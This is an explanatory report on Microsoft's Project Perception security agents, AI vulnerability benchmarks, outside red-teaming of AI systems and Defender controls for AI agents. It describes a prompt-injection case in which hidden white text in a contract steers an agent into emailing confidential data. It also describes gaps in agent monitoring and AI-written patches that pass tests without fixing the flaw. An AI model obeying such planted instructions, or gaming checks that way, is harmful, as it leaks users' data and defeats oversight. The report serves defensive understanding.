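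TrendAI counted only inputs that crashed the old version and not the patched one, so its 97% is better than Microsoft's 96%, which counted any crash. But TrendAI reached that score after 60 rounds of development on a fixed set of tasks. AESIR stores what worked and reuses it on similar tasks. Its memory holds more than 15,500 successful inputs from over 180 projects, nearly as many projects as CyberGym contains. About 30% of its solutions involved no language model, because fuzzing from good starting inputs was enough.

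This is good engineering for a company that scans the same projects repeatedly, and the model fees came to only about $6,000. But the score is harder to interpret as a test result, because a system that has practised on a set of projects 60 times may do much worse on new ones.

The security company depthfirst raised a similar concern about the whole leaderboard in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. It argued that Level 1 is saturated, meaning the best scores are too close to the ceiling to reveal much. Some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between a description, its patch and the expected crash. The difference between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark more than ability.

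The evidence mostly supports this. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 300 tasks by hand and found that their filter for informative descriptions was right 96% of the time. If the whole set is similar, about 60 tasks have poor descriptions, which is enough to obscure a difference of a few points between systems. TrendAI's 97% score suggests that the true ceiling is higher than depthfirst implied, but the effort needed to reach it is consistent with the point about tuning. CyberGym can still distinguish a system that scores 60% from one that scores 90%, but it is much less useful for ranking the top systems.

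Microsoft had made some of these points itself in a June post, before the launch. It labelled the 96.5% an any-crash score and explained that this included flaws other than the target. It said the result showed that MDASH could reason about a broad set of known vulnerabilities, whereas real discovery "involves ambiguity, incomplete information" and software that keeps changing. It also wanted to help make the benchmark more realistic. Wiz acknowledged that reproducing a known flaw is arguably easier than finding an unknown one.

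These cautions address much of the criticism of the June score. They are a weaker defense of the July chart, which put Microsoft's any-crash score next to its rivals' target scores. Microsoft left the chart in place when it added the clarification, so a reader who stops before the end of the page still sees a ten-point lead.

### A harder benchmark

The Berkeley group had already built a more demanding test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which contains 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. "E2E" stands for end to end, because an agent has to find a flaw, prove it and patch it. The agent receives the code and scripts for building and testing it, but no description of the flaw.

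*Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Berkeley RDI, the research centre behind the benchmark, explains the grading. The agent must produce an input that crashes the unpatched program, then a patch that stops that crash and leaves the program able to pass the project's own tests. A further check shows whether the agent fixed the flaw the researchers had in mind, but the agent can succeed without passing it.

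In June, the strongest agents could patch about 80% of the flaws when told what to fix. The newest models succeeded in about 60% of tasks when they had to find the flaw themselves. That 60% includes tasks where they found and fixed a valid flaw other than the intended one, and the share for the intended flaw was much lower. Accepting other flaws is fairer here than in CyberGym's Level 1, because these agents weren't told which flaw to look for.

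The tests miss some bad patches. A small fraction of the patches that passed only added a check where the program crashed and did not fix the underlying mistake. Berkeley RDI recommends treating the patches as candidates for human review.

Scores on this benchmark are also rising quickly. In November, Microsoft reported that MAI Cyber 2 Flash scored 92.3% on 813 of the tasks, far above the 60% of five months earlier. How much of that rise is real depends partly on whether both scores measure the same thing, since a high score is easier to reach if a model only has to find and prove a flaw than if it must also produce a working patch.

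## How Perception's agents find, judge and fix weaknesses

CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E test how well AI systems handle flaws in source code. But an organisation with well-written software can still lose data, for example if an attacker steals a password or an old account has permissions that nobody remembers granting. Microsoft designed Perception to deal with both kinds of weakness. MDASH covers the flaws in code, so its benchmark score and cost saving don't measure how well Perception handles the other kind.

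### The six layers

Microsoft calls the design a "cyber stack". Its lower layers gather and organise information, and its upper layers decide on changes and make them. The table combines Microsoft's launch description with details from analysts who covered the event.

| Layer | What it does | What supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Signals and sensors | Record activity on devices, accounts and cloud services | Defender, Entra ID, Sentinel, Azure Resource Manager and others |
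| Context | Joins the records into a current picture of the organisation | Graphs that Microsoft builds from those products' data |
| Models | Reason about the evidence | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, at first only inside MDASH, and larger general models |
| Harness | Assigns work to agents and models | Perception's orchestrator, with Agent 365 managing the agents' identities |
| Agents | Look for ways in, judge findings and make repairs | Perception's red, blue and green agents, at first inside Defender |
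| Actuators | Carry out the agents' decisions | Microsoft's security products |

Many customers already use the products that supply the signals. Defender for Endpoint records what programs do on laptops and servers. Entra ID handles logins and permissions, Sentinel collects logs from many systems, and Azure Resource Manager tracks what an organisation runs in Microsoft's cloud. Other sources flag unusual behaviour by a user or machine, list known weaknesses and provide research on attackers.

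Microsoft says Perception picks a model for each task based on quality, reliability, speed and cost, but the launch post names specific models only for the work on software vulnerabilities.

In the harness, an orchestrator agent assigns each piece of work to an agent, and a shared channel called a message bus carries results from one agent to the next, according to Montenegro's *Microsoft's Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert* (2026). The technology reseller World Wide Technology reported in *Microsoft's Project Perception makes a statement on Agentic AI defense* that Suleyman compared the harness to a router that sends each task to a suitable model.

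Microsoft explained the actuators least, and Foley noted that officials gave no specifics about how they would work. In an interview in CRN's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Gives Partners New Security AI Tools*, Aleš Holeček, the chief architect of Microsoft Security, argued that the company's advantage is its huge base of installed sensors that can also carry out repairs. Defender, for instance, can both report a suspicious program on a laptop and cut that laptop off from the network. An actuator is therefore probably more a way for agents to use controls that Microsoft's products already have than a new component.

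### The security context

Security products produce separate records of logins, missing updates and permission changes. To judge any of these records, an analyst usually has to look up who owns the account, what the machine does and what else it can reach. An AI agent would have to do the same, and processing each record would use tokens.

Microsoft joins the records in advance by turning them into graphs, in which the points are things such as accounts, machines and databases and the links are relations between them, such as "logs in to" or "can read". Microsoft's diagram of the system includes an identity graph of accounts and their permissions, an exposure graph of weaknesses, and a process tree that records which program started which. It also includes graphs that trace lateral movement, which is an attacker's progress from one machine to the next, and complete routes of attack. Perception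 updates the graphs in near real time, and all the agents use them.

In a hypothetical case, an agent that needs to know who uses a certain server might read 10,000 login records of 100 tokens each, which takes a million tokens. A graph that already holds the answer might return a list of 20 accounts in a few hundred tokens. Microsoft says the context also makes the agents' reasoning more accurate and consistent, but the launch post gives no measurements of the accuracy or the token savings.

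A graph can also reveal something that no single record contains. At an invented company, a contractor named Priya uses a laptop called L-12. The company also has a print server, a customer database and an account named "backup" that copies files every night.

| Record | How it looks alone | Link in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| L-12 lacks a security update | Routine, since 300 other laptops lack it too | Internet → L-12 |
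| Priya logs in to L-12 | Normal | L-12 → Priya's account |
| Priya is in the print support group, which administers the print server | Normal for her job | Priya's account → print server |
| The backup account stays logged in on the print server | Normal | Print server → backup account |
| The backup account can read the customer database | Necessary for backups | Backup account → customer database |

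Only the missing update would cause an alert, which an analyst would probably give low priority. But in the graph, the five links form a route from the internet to the customer database.

The graph also helps to choose a repair. Updating L-12 closes the route through Priya's laptop, but the same route stays open through the outdated laptop of any other member of the print support group. If the backup account logged out of the print server after each job, the route would close for all of them. Another laptop might have a much more serious flaw but belong to someone who can reach only her own files. Its repair would come first if flaws were ranked by severity alone, but it can wait because an attacker could go no further from there.

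Analysts found this layer more interesting than the agents. theCUBE Research's *Microsoft Just Described What AI-Native Cybersecurity Looks Like* called shared context the foundation for everything else and warned that an agent with outdated context may approve access it should have blocked. Montenegro asked how accurately the graph reflects reality. Intrusions often start in places an inventory misses, such as services staff set up without telling IT or accounts nobody manages.

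If no sensor covered the print server in the invented company, the graph would lack the link to the backup account. The route would still be open, but it would be missing from the graph, so an agent would have no reason to suspect it. Security staff already face a similar problem. Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, pointed out that an attack-detection rule fails silently if it relies on a data field that is empty in a customer's system, and that a chain of agents would fail just as silently, "only faster and at scale".

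### What the agents do and hand on

Red agents look for routes an attacker could take and pass on possible routes with the evidence for them. Microsoft also says they "simulate attacks", but the launch post does not explain whether this means reasoning about the graph or probing the customer's systems, which could disrupt them.

Blue agents investigate threats, and Microsoft (2026) later gave names to some of them at its Ignite conference in November. The Triage Agent decides whether an alert is a real threat and explains its reasoning. For confirmed threats, the Attack Investigation Agent examines activity across devices, accounts, email and cloud services, including activity that set off no alert. It then reconstructs the sequence of events, lists what the attacker compromised and recommends a response, such as isolating a device. The Detection Authoring Agent writes rules to detect similar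 activity in future.

Green agents make repairs, such as correcting code, tightening a permission or choosing a safer setting. If a person has to approve a change first, the agents propose it instead.

Microsoft has not been consistent about which agents set priorities. At the launch, blue agents determined which risks were meaningful, but in November green agents identified "the exposures that matter most". The later division seems more sensible, because judging whether an alert is a real attack depends on what has happened, while choosing which weakness to fix first depends on what could happen and how hard the fix would be. For a customer, though, the change means that the agent proposing a repair may also have decided that it was urgent.

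A playbook coordinates the agents on one task. The customer can pick a playbook or describe a goal in ordinary language, and according to Microsoft's product page, Perception then assigns the right agents. By November, an event such as a new alert could also start the triage and investigation playbooks, so the agents could begin before an analyst opened the case.

Each run takes place in a session. The session records what the agents did and recommended, and what people approved or changed, according to *Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (2026), a United Nations University article that reviews Microsoft's documentation. A user can read an agent's reasoning, reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the session.

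In the invented company, a playbook might begin with a red agent reporting the route from L-12 to the customer database. A blue agent would search the login history for signs that someone had already used the route. If it found none, a green agent would propose that the backup account log out after each job. After a person approved the change and it took effect, a red agent could look for the route again. Microsoft calls this a closed loop because the result of each repair becomes evidence for the next round.

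Agents that hand work on automatically save time, but they also pass on mistakes. Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right* warned that agents may take a different path each time they run and that errors can cascade through a system of them. If five agents in a row were each right 95% of the time, and none caught another's mistakes, the chain would be right only about 77% of the time. A blue agent would improve on this by carefully checking the red agent's evidence, but not by accepting the evidence and merely ranking it.

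### From a threat report to a code change

Microsoft's main demonstration at the launch focused on hardening a web application, a program that people use through a browser. Forrester and Montenegro gave consistent accounts of it.

It began with threat intelligence, published or private research on what attackers are doing. Blue agents evaluated this research and passed the relevant parts to the red agents. So the work does not always start with the red agents, although Microsoft's diagrams suggest it does.

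The red agents then gathered information about the application, considered how an attacker might get in and scanned it for vulnerabilities. The flaws in the demonstration included SQL injection and cross-site scripting. SQL injection is possible when a program mixes a visitor's input into a database command, so the database may treat the input as part of the command. Cross-site scripting is possible when a site puts one visitor's input into a page without making it safe, so another visitor's browser may run it as code.

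Blue agents then investigated and ranked the possible attacks. They also wrote new detection rules, which can partly protect the application during the days a developer may need to review a fix.

Finally, green agents drafted fixes and opened a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to change a project's code. It shows the old and new lines side by side, and the change normally takes effect only after a developer accepts it. Developers can also call Perception's agents from a command line through a Microsoft server that uses MCP, a common standard for connecting AI systems to tools.

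Microsoft claimed that one workflow condenses about 146 hours of specialists' time, or more than three and a half working weeks, Montenegro reported. The claimed saving is hard to judge without knowing whether Microsoft timed real specialists or estimated their hours, and how long people then spent checking the result. The faulty AI-written patches in the DARPA contest suggest that checking can take substantial time.

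The demonstration is good evidence that the agents can pass work from a report to a proposed fix, but weaker evidence that they can find difficult flaws. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are among the best-known weaknesses in web applications, and security scanners have looked for them for many years. Microsoft also chose the application, and a prepared demonstration cannot show how often the agents miss a flaw or raise a false alarm.

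Montenegro's broader objection, which he put to Microsoft, was that everything in the demonstration can be expressed in code, whereas many real intrusions start with a person. He gave the example of Octo Tempest, a criminal group that talks help-desk staff into giving it access. Microsoft replied that finding flaws has become so cheap that securing applications and watching for attacks are merging, and that the same agents can pursue stolen credentials. Montenegro considered this reasonable but wanted to see it happen.

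The design of the security context partly supports Microsoft's reply. Agents cannot stop an attacker from tricking someone over the phone, but the graph can show what an attacker could reach from Priya's account, however they got into it. Perception could therefore limit the damage from a stolen password even if it cannot prevent the theft. The blue agents that Microsoft described in November also go well beyond web applications, following evidence through accounts and email.

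Microsoft has since used the same starting point for another threat, called ARTEX. *Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) describes how the system turned a single article about ARTEX into checks for exposure, detection rules and a ranked list of fixes. This is again Microsoft's own account of a case it selected.

### How Perception differs from MDASH and Security Copilot

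Microsoft now has three AI security systems with overlapping descriptions. Trent remarked that the overlap confuses people more than the differences do, and some accounts of the launch support his view. Foley wrote that MDASH would orchestrate the agents and models in Perception, and the UNU article also puts MDASH underneath the agents. Microsoft's *Unified AI Defense* (2026), published in August, describes MDASH more narrowly, as a specialised scanner of source code. This is closer to the launch post, which presents MDASH as the team of agents for software vulnerabilities.

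MDASH gives Perception confirmed vulnerabilities and guidance on fixing them, which Microsoft says "can inform broader Project Perception workflows". That wording does not guarantee that every finding reaches Perception automatically. MDASH cannot determine from source code alone which machines run it or who can reach them, but Perception's context could supply that information. It would help in judging urgency, because the same flaw is more urgent in a public website that handles payments than in an internal tool that three people use.

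Security Copilot, which Microsoft introduced in 2023, is mainly a chat assistant. An analyst might ask it to explain an alert or summarise an incident before deciding what to do. Microsoft called Perception "AI that acts" and Security Copilot "AI that assists". The two work together, but Microsoft charges for them separately.

The slogan exaggerates the difference. Security Copilot already had its own agents, and Microsoft's August comparison lists them among Security Copilot's features. Forrester had heard good reports of one of Microsoft's earlier agents, which sorts suspected phishing emails. Montenegro noted that the first preview of Perception did not include repairs without human approval, so it too mostly assisted. Perception clearly adds coordination, since its orchestrator can take the answer from one step and start the next, which a person usually has to do with Security Copilot.

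### Wiz had the three colours first

Wiz, the cloud security company that had beaten MDASH on the CyberGym leaderboard, introduced its own red, blue and green agents in March 2026, just after Google completed its purchase of the company. Techzine's *Google Cloud expands its AI security capabilities through Wiz integration* (2026) reported the launch, which came four months before Microsoft launched its very similar design.

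| | Perception | Wiz |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Looks for routes of attack and scans for flaws | Tests web applications and the interfaces through which programs exchange data |
| Blue | Investigates alerts and writes detection rules | Investigates threats and gives a verdict with its evidence |
| Green | Proposes or makes repairs | Traces a problem to its cause and owner, then recommends a fix |
| Shared picture | Security context | Security Graph |
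| Coordination | Orchestrator and playbooks | Workflows that customers assemble |

Wiz illustrated its system with an AI chatbot that was open to the internet. The Red Agent found that outsiders could get past the login and obtain personal and financial data. The Green Agent identified the cause of the flaw, the developer responsible and the steps to fix it. Meanwhile, the Blue Agent investigated suspicious activity on the system that hosted the chatbot to see whether someone was already exploiting the flaw. Microsoft's demonstration is nearly the same, except that it starts with a threat report and ends with a pull request.

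The graph is not unique to Microsoft either. Francis deSouza, who heads security products at Google Cloud, said in ITPro's *The goal for this year will be to automate all security processes* (2026) that red teams typically test from the outside, whereas Wiz's Red Agent also uses what Wiz can see inside a customer's cloud. Wiz's Blue Agent can trace suspicious behaviour to the code change behind it, which helps it tell an attack from unusual but legitimate program activity.

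Forrester nevertheless saw something new in Perception, writing that Wiz gives users ways to coordinate its agents, while Microsoft's agents coordinate with each other. A Wiz customer uses a drag-and-drop tool to decide when each agent acts and when a person has to approve. For example, a workflow can block public access to stored files if the Green Agent is highly confident, and otherwise ask a developer. Microsoft's orchestrator can choose the agents itself from a stated goal, but its playbooks are also set workflows, so the difference is real but smaller than it sounds. A flexible sequence should cope better with cases nobody planned for, though it is harder to check afterwards than a fixed one. Neither company has published a test of which works better.

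Wiz has published more about results. It says that 70% of the organisations that turned on the Red Agent during its preview discovered a high or critical vulnerability they had not known about, and that the agent found more than 10,000 critical risks in all. Wiz did not give the false alarm rate. On its busiest day the agent scanned 350,000 assets using 480 billion tokens, or about 1.4 million tokens per asset. This somewhat supports Microsoft's argument that constant testing is affordable only with cheap models and context that agents do not have to rebuild.

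Perception's clearest advantage is its reach inside organisations that already depend on Microsoft. Wiz concentrates on cloud systems, including those of Google's competitors, whereas Microsoft also runs many companies' laptops, email and employee accounts. Montenegro cited a July 2026 survey in which about three-quarters of 953 respondents used Microsoft for security. He concluded that this presence sets Microsoft apart more than its agents do, since every large security company now offers some version of these agents. Microsoft's presence gives Perception more signals to work from and more places to make repairs, but the advantage shrinks for customers whose important systems come from other companies. Microsoft began to address this in November by letting several blue agents use data from certain outside vendors.

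## Protecting AI systems: outside red teams and controls on customers' agents

Perception's agents read code, logs and reports about new threats, and an attacker may have written some of that text to mislead them. Every company that uses AI agents has the same problem. Two of the measures Microsoft announced in July 2026 address weaknesses in AI systems. EXTRA brings in outsiders to look for these weaknesses, and new controls in Defender let customers watch and stop the agents they run.

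### Why Microsoft wants outside testers

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) notes that Microsoft's AI red team works independently of the teams that build its products. This probably makes it easier for testers to report bad news, but it doesn't broaden their expertise. Microsoft argued in the EXTRA announcement that many of the most dangerous failures depend on the language, region or specialist field, and that no single internal team can fully cover all of these.

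A tester needs such knowledge to write a convincing attack and to notice when it works. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in a language that was rare in its safety training. Machine translation would help an English-speaking tester try this, but it would not help them recognise that an innocent-looking reply repeats a rumour that has led to violence in one part of a country. Similarly, a tester may need to be a chemist to tell whether a model's instructions would work.

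Microsoft's own red team is fairly diverse. Siva Kumar (2025) wrote in *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that its members spoke 17 languages, though people use AI models in many more. Microsoft had already argued, in lessons from its red teaming published in January 2025, that only people from different cultures, working together, could develop tests for different political and cultural settings. The argument is sensible, but it would have been stronger with an example of a failure that Microsoft's team missed and an outsider caught.

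Before EXTRA, Microsoft had a team that coordinated external red teams, and outside experts had helped evaluate its most capable models, according to *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*. EXTRA adds a standing network of testers and money for academic research.

### The labs and the money

Microsoft published the EXTRA announcement on 27 July, the day it presented its other projects at the San Francisco event. The University of Washington announced its lab's selection the same day. Infosecurity Magazine mistakenly dated Microsoft's announcement 17 July.

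The first part of EXTRA consists of unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs in North America, South America, Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia. Two recipients have described theirs:

- The Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington received $25,000. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, explains that Tseng studies digital safety and how to design systems that anticipate misuse.
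- The Alignment Research Group at New York University also received $25,000, according to NYU (2026). Sam Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren lead the group, which studies language models with a view to the long-term effects of deploying highly capable AI.

Neither university named a new project that the money would pay for. The gifts support work already under way, which is what Microsoft intended.

Microsoft's announcement also quotes Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras in India. Ravindran said that partnerships such as EXTRA draw attention to local risks in places with few resources. Both are probably connected with the programme, but the quotations don't confirm that their labs received gifts.

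If all 18 labs received $25,000 each, the gifts total $450,000, which is very little for Microsoft. At an American university, $25,000 probably covers only part of one doctoral student's costs for a year. It could go further at a small lab in a poorer country, where research usually costs less.

The second part is a network of researchers, practitioners and regional experts who participate directly in red-team exercises. Microsoft wants people who know a particular kind of attack, language, culture or technical field. The network seems more likely than the labs to find flaws in Microsoft's own systems, since the labs may study whatever they like. But Microsoft has not said how many specialists have joined, what it pays them or which systems they test.

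### How independent the outsiders are

Microsoft says it does not want to direct the labs' research towards product requirements or set deliverables. Under those terms, a lab could spend its gift on work that embarrasses the company. The gifts are also small, which helps the labs stay independent, because no established lab would have to close if Microsoft withdrew the money.

But Microsoft chose the recipients, and would presumably also choose who received any further gifts. It described its criteria only in general terms, saying that it was supporting researchers already investigating difficult questions in AI safety. At least one recipient has close ties to the company. Tseng came to Washington in spring 2026 from a fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she worked on AI safety, Pistorius reported. That experience may well make her research better informed, but it also makes her lab less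 of an outsider to Microsoft.

Access to models matters more than the source of the money. An unrestricted gift doesn't by itself let a lab examine a model before release, see how Microsoft trained it or learn which earlier tests it failed. Papernot said in the announcement that partnerships give researchers access to frontier technology, but in describing the gifts, Microsoft promises only money.

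The specialists must have some access to the systems they attack, but Microsoft has not said whether they may publish their findings, or whether it has to respond to those findings before releasing a product. A tester who must keep a serious flaw confidential can still help Microsoft fix it, but customers learn nothing about how safe the system was.

In February, Microsoft joined the Alignment Project, a UK programme that funds research on making AI systems behave as intended. The UK science department, DSIT (2026), lists the project's advisers by name, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Microsoft named no comparable board of advisers for EXTRA.

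### Government testing and bug bounties

Microsoft has two other ways of getting outsiders to test its systems. On 5 May it announced agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026), the agreements include joint work to test Microsoft's most advanced models for risks to national security and public safety.

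Microsoft will work with CAISI to develop better methods for adversarial testing, including shared datasets and repeatable procedures. It will also study with AISI how to evaluate dangerous abilities, whether safeguards against them work, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations.

These institutes have expertise from government agencies that deal with secret threats, which few university labs can offer, and they don't depend on Microsoft for money. Microsoft did not say whether they would receive models before release or could publish a critical result without Microsoft's consent. It promised to share what it learns, but this leaves it much of the choice about what to disclose.

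Unlike these gifts, bug bounties are paid after a researcher has found a flaw. Microsoft paid 562 researchers in 64 countries more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). The largest single reward was $200,000, eight times the gift to either of the two labs. These figures cover all of Microsoft's bounty programmes, and the company gave no separate total for flaws in AI systems.

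| Arrangement | Who takes part | What Microsoft provides | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXTRA gifts | 18 labs it selected | Money, with no required results | Research it does not direct |
| EXTRA network | Specialists it recruits | A role in red-team exercises | Findings about particular systems |
| Government agreements | CAISI and AISI | Joint work on testing its models | Expertise in national security and better test methods |
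| Bug bounties | Researchers who report eligible flaws | Payment for each eligible report | Specific flaws to fix |

The bounties are the most open of these arrangements, since researchers can look for flaws without an invitation. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of their growth to a policy that widened the range of eligible flaws and led to more than 300 extra reports and $800,000 in awards. But average earnings per researcher fell from about $49,000 to $35,000 as more people took part.

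Microsoft still decides which vulnerability reports to pay for. A researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse accused the company of mishandling reports and withholding rewards, then published working exploits for unpatched flaws, which put customers at risk.

EXTRA could cover problems that are poorly suited to bounties. A bounty works best when both sides can agree that a flaw exists, such as an input that crashes a program. A chatbot's tendency to give poor advice to distressed people in one language is much harder to set a price on. Studying such a problem may take months and may produce a better test instead of a single bug.

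By early December 2026, just over four months after the announcement, no published finding appeared to be credited to EXTRA. That is too soon to expect much from academic research, and labs that received unrestricted gifts don't have to credit EXTRA in their results. The specialists could have produced something faster, perhaps in private. So far, EXTRA has expanded the group of people Microsoft supports or consults, but outsiders can't tell whether it has made any AI system safer.

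### How a document can mislead an agent

EXTRA looks for weaknesses in AI systems, and the new Defender features are designed for systems where some weaknesses remain. They mainly address prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them as well as, or instead of, its user's instructions.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a supplier's contract. The agent can read the company's files and send email. Someone has hidden an instruction in the contract, in white text on a white background, to send the company's price list to an outside address. The employee doesn't see the instruction, but the agent reads it with the rest of the text and may treat it as part of its task.

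The problem resembles SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by passing commands and data to the database separately. A language model has no equally firm boundary between them, because it processes the user's request and the contract as one sequence of tokens. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in documents, but training only makes it less likely to follow them.

Ordinary security software may also detect nothing wrong. pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* explains that such software looks mainly at files, programs and network activity, rather than at whether something a trusted agent has just read is manipulating it. In the contract example, the company approved the agent, the file contains no malicious code, and the agent has permission to do everything it does.

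### Finding the agents and checking their permissions

A company first needs to know which agents it has. Agent 365, which Microsoft launched in May 2026, keeps a central register of them. Customers had registered more than 50 million agents by November, according to Microsoft (2026). That number shows how widely companies use agents, but it does not measure how well they control them.

*Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) lists the kinds of AI agents that Defender can monitor. Some come from Copilot Studio, which lets employees build agents with little or no programming, or from Foundry, Microsoft's platform for professional developers. Others come from outside Microsoft and connect to Agent 365 through a software kit. Each managed agent has its own identity in Entra, with a named owner, a login history and a risk score, so investigators can tell its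 actions from those of the person it works for.

Agents that employees install on their computers are harder to track. According to Microsoft (2026), Defender searches managed Windows and Mac computers for them, and by June it recognised more than 25 types of local agents and MCP servers (programs that connect agents to tools).

Defender then assesses how each agent's settings and permissions expose the company to attack. For local agents, it shows which outside services an agent can reach and whether "auto-approve" is on, according to Microsoft. That setting lets an agent act without asking its user each time.

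In the contract example, such a check could warn that the agent reads documents from outsiders, has access to confidential files and can send email without approval. Removing any one of these would stop the attack or give the employee a chance to stop it, even if no software detected the hidden sentence. But the company would also lose some of the convenience it wanted from the agent.

### Stopping an agent before it acts

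The last layer of protection operates while the agent is running. An agent sends an email or opens a file by making a tool call, a request to another program. Defender can inspect this request before the program carries it out. In the contract example, if an agent asked to summarise a document tried to email a confidential attachment, Defender could block the email and record the event for the security team.

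Microsoft (2026) had already described such checks for Copilot Studio agents in January. The July update brought the checks for several kinds of cloud agent together under Agent 365. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Targets AI-Era Threats with Project Perception and Stronger Agent Security* also describes a public preview for agents on Windows computers. In that preview, Defender can examine the user's prompts, the agent's tool calls and the material that the tools return, which is where the hidden sentence would appear.

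Microsoft also tried to keep malicious text from reaching agents. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a Defender feature that isolates emails containing instructions aimed at AI systems before they reach the inbox. Another preview lets administrators stop Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's office assistant, from using any email from outside the organisation. This control doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it also blocks harmless emails, so Copilot could no longer summarise a customer's emailed complaint.

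### Where the protection stops

According to Scalzi, the default rules in Defender only audit suspicious actions, recording them without blocking them. An administrator has to create a rule to block them, so customers can easily have less protection than they think.

Companies with existing Agent 365 rules could have lost protection when Microsoft moved these features to Agent 365 on 1 July. The rules stopped blocking until administrators set them up again, as Microsoft warned in its documentation. From that day, customers also needed an Agent 365 licence to keep the agent protections they had received through other Defender products. Miller (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, concluded that the move increased costs.

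Trent pointed out that Agent 365 checks only tool calls that go through Microsoft's own Work IQ connection or through tools the customer has registered. An agent that sends email through an unregistered tool could therefore appear in the customer's inventory while its most dangerous actions went unchecked.

Defender could find more than 25 types of agents and MCP servers on employees' computers, but Scalzi listed only four products whose behaviour it could check in November: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and two versions of GitHub Copilot. The feature still required a test version of Defender, and he advised companies to try it on a few machines first.

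Microsoft's July announcement gave no figures for how many attacks these features stop or how often they interrupt legitimate work. Both figures matter because attacks are rare compared with ordinary tool calls. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day, and ten are attacks. If Defender caught 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocked one in a thousand legitimate calls, it would stop nine attacks, miss one, and block about 100 harmless calls. About one in twelve blocked calls would be an attack.

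This helps explain why experienced users give different advice. Scalzi recommends a blocking rule that covers every agent with all protections switched on. Trent suggests starting with narrow rules and extending them as confidence grows. Trent's approach is safer for agents that run important business processes, where a wrong block could delay payments or orders. Scalzi's makes more sense for an agent like the one in the contract example, which reads outsiders' documents and can send confidential files, because one missed attack could do far more harm than many interrupted summaries.

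## Perception from preview to December 2026: control, price and results

Perception opened in preview on 3 August 2026 inside Microsoft Defender, and Microsoft planned to extend it to its other security products over time. Early reports differed on who could use the preview. CRN and Forrester expected it to be private, and Forrester said it was for a select group of customers. Foley wrote that it would be open worldwide to business customers who were already testing MDASH, while Infosecurity Magazine reported that it would be open to all Microsoft customers.

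Those four accounts appeared before the preview opened. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* (2026) appeared the day after and, like the later UNU article, described the preview as public. That is probably right, though TechRepublic noted that Microsoft had not published detailed eligibility rules.

The most important limit was on repairs, which green agents could propose but not make without a person's approval. Montenegro reported that Microsoft planned to relax this limit later in 2026 for steps that are easy to reverse, such as cutting a computer off from the network. Riskier steps, such as patching a machine, would still need approval. Google had been similarly careful with CodeMender, an AI system that rewrites vulnerable code but lets a developer decide whether to use the result. Montenegro agreed with Microsoft's caution, but pointed out that most of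 Perception's value lies in the actions Microsoft did not yet let it take on its own.

Customers also have limited control over the playbooks. On its current product page, Microsoft does not mention letting them write or edit a playbook. A company with unusual procedures might want that option, especially since Wiz lets customers build their own workflows.

### One repair, step by step

In the invented company used earlier to describe Perception's design, an attacker could get from a contractor's laptop to the customer database because the backup account stayed logged in on a print server. A green agent proposes logging the account out after each job.

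According to UNU's summary of Microsoft's documentation, roles determine which employees may deploy, configure or work with agents. A customer could therefore let one group set up agents and another approve their repairs. UNU advises customers to check that they can enforce this separation.

Like other managed agents, the green agent has its own identity in Entra, so the records should show its changes under its own name. According to Microsoft's *Manage agents*, an administrator can create these identities from a template with preset permissions, assign each agent a sponsor who is accountable for it, and regularly review what it can access.

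Microsoft says Perception follows the customer's existing policies and gives agents the least access they need. This agent would need to see the route to the database and change how the backup account logs in, but not read any customer records. Narrow permissions would therefore keep an attacker who tricked the agent from reading those records.

Microsoft says that Perception asks for approval before "critical" or "high-impact" actions, but its product page does not define either term. UNU says that such actions "can" require approval, which suggests that approval may depend on the customer's settings. The definition matters even for this small repair. If the backup software needs the account to stay logged in, logging it out will make the next backup fail. The impact of a change depends on how the company uses the system, which an agent may not know.

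If the repair needs approval, a reviewer can accept it, reject it or suggest an alternative, such as running backups from a server that the print support group does not control. The reviewer can also stop the whole session, but that would not necessarily undo changes the agents had already made.

Once the reviewer approves, the agent makes the change. If the backup fails that night, an engineer can check the session's record to see what changed and who approved it. But the record will not prevent the failure, and it helps only if somebody notices the missing backup and suspects Perception.

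### Where the controls could fail

In August, UNU observed that Microsoft had published no record of how these controls behave when an agent is wrong, manipulated or working from bad information. None appears to have come out by early December, so the objections below concern the design of the controls and can't yet be settled by test results.

Errors can spread from one agent to the next, so Forrester advised customers to insist on detailed records of what each agent does, which Microsoft says it provides. Human approval can also stop a bad repair, but neither control reliably catches an attack that an agent has wrongly dismissed. In the version of Perception that Microsoft described in November, an alert that the Triage Agent dismisses does not go on to the Attack Investigation Agent, so there is no repair for anyone to approve.

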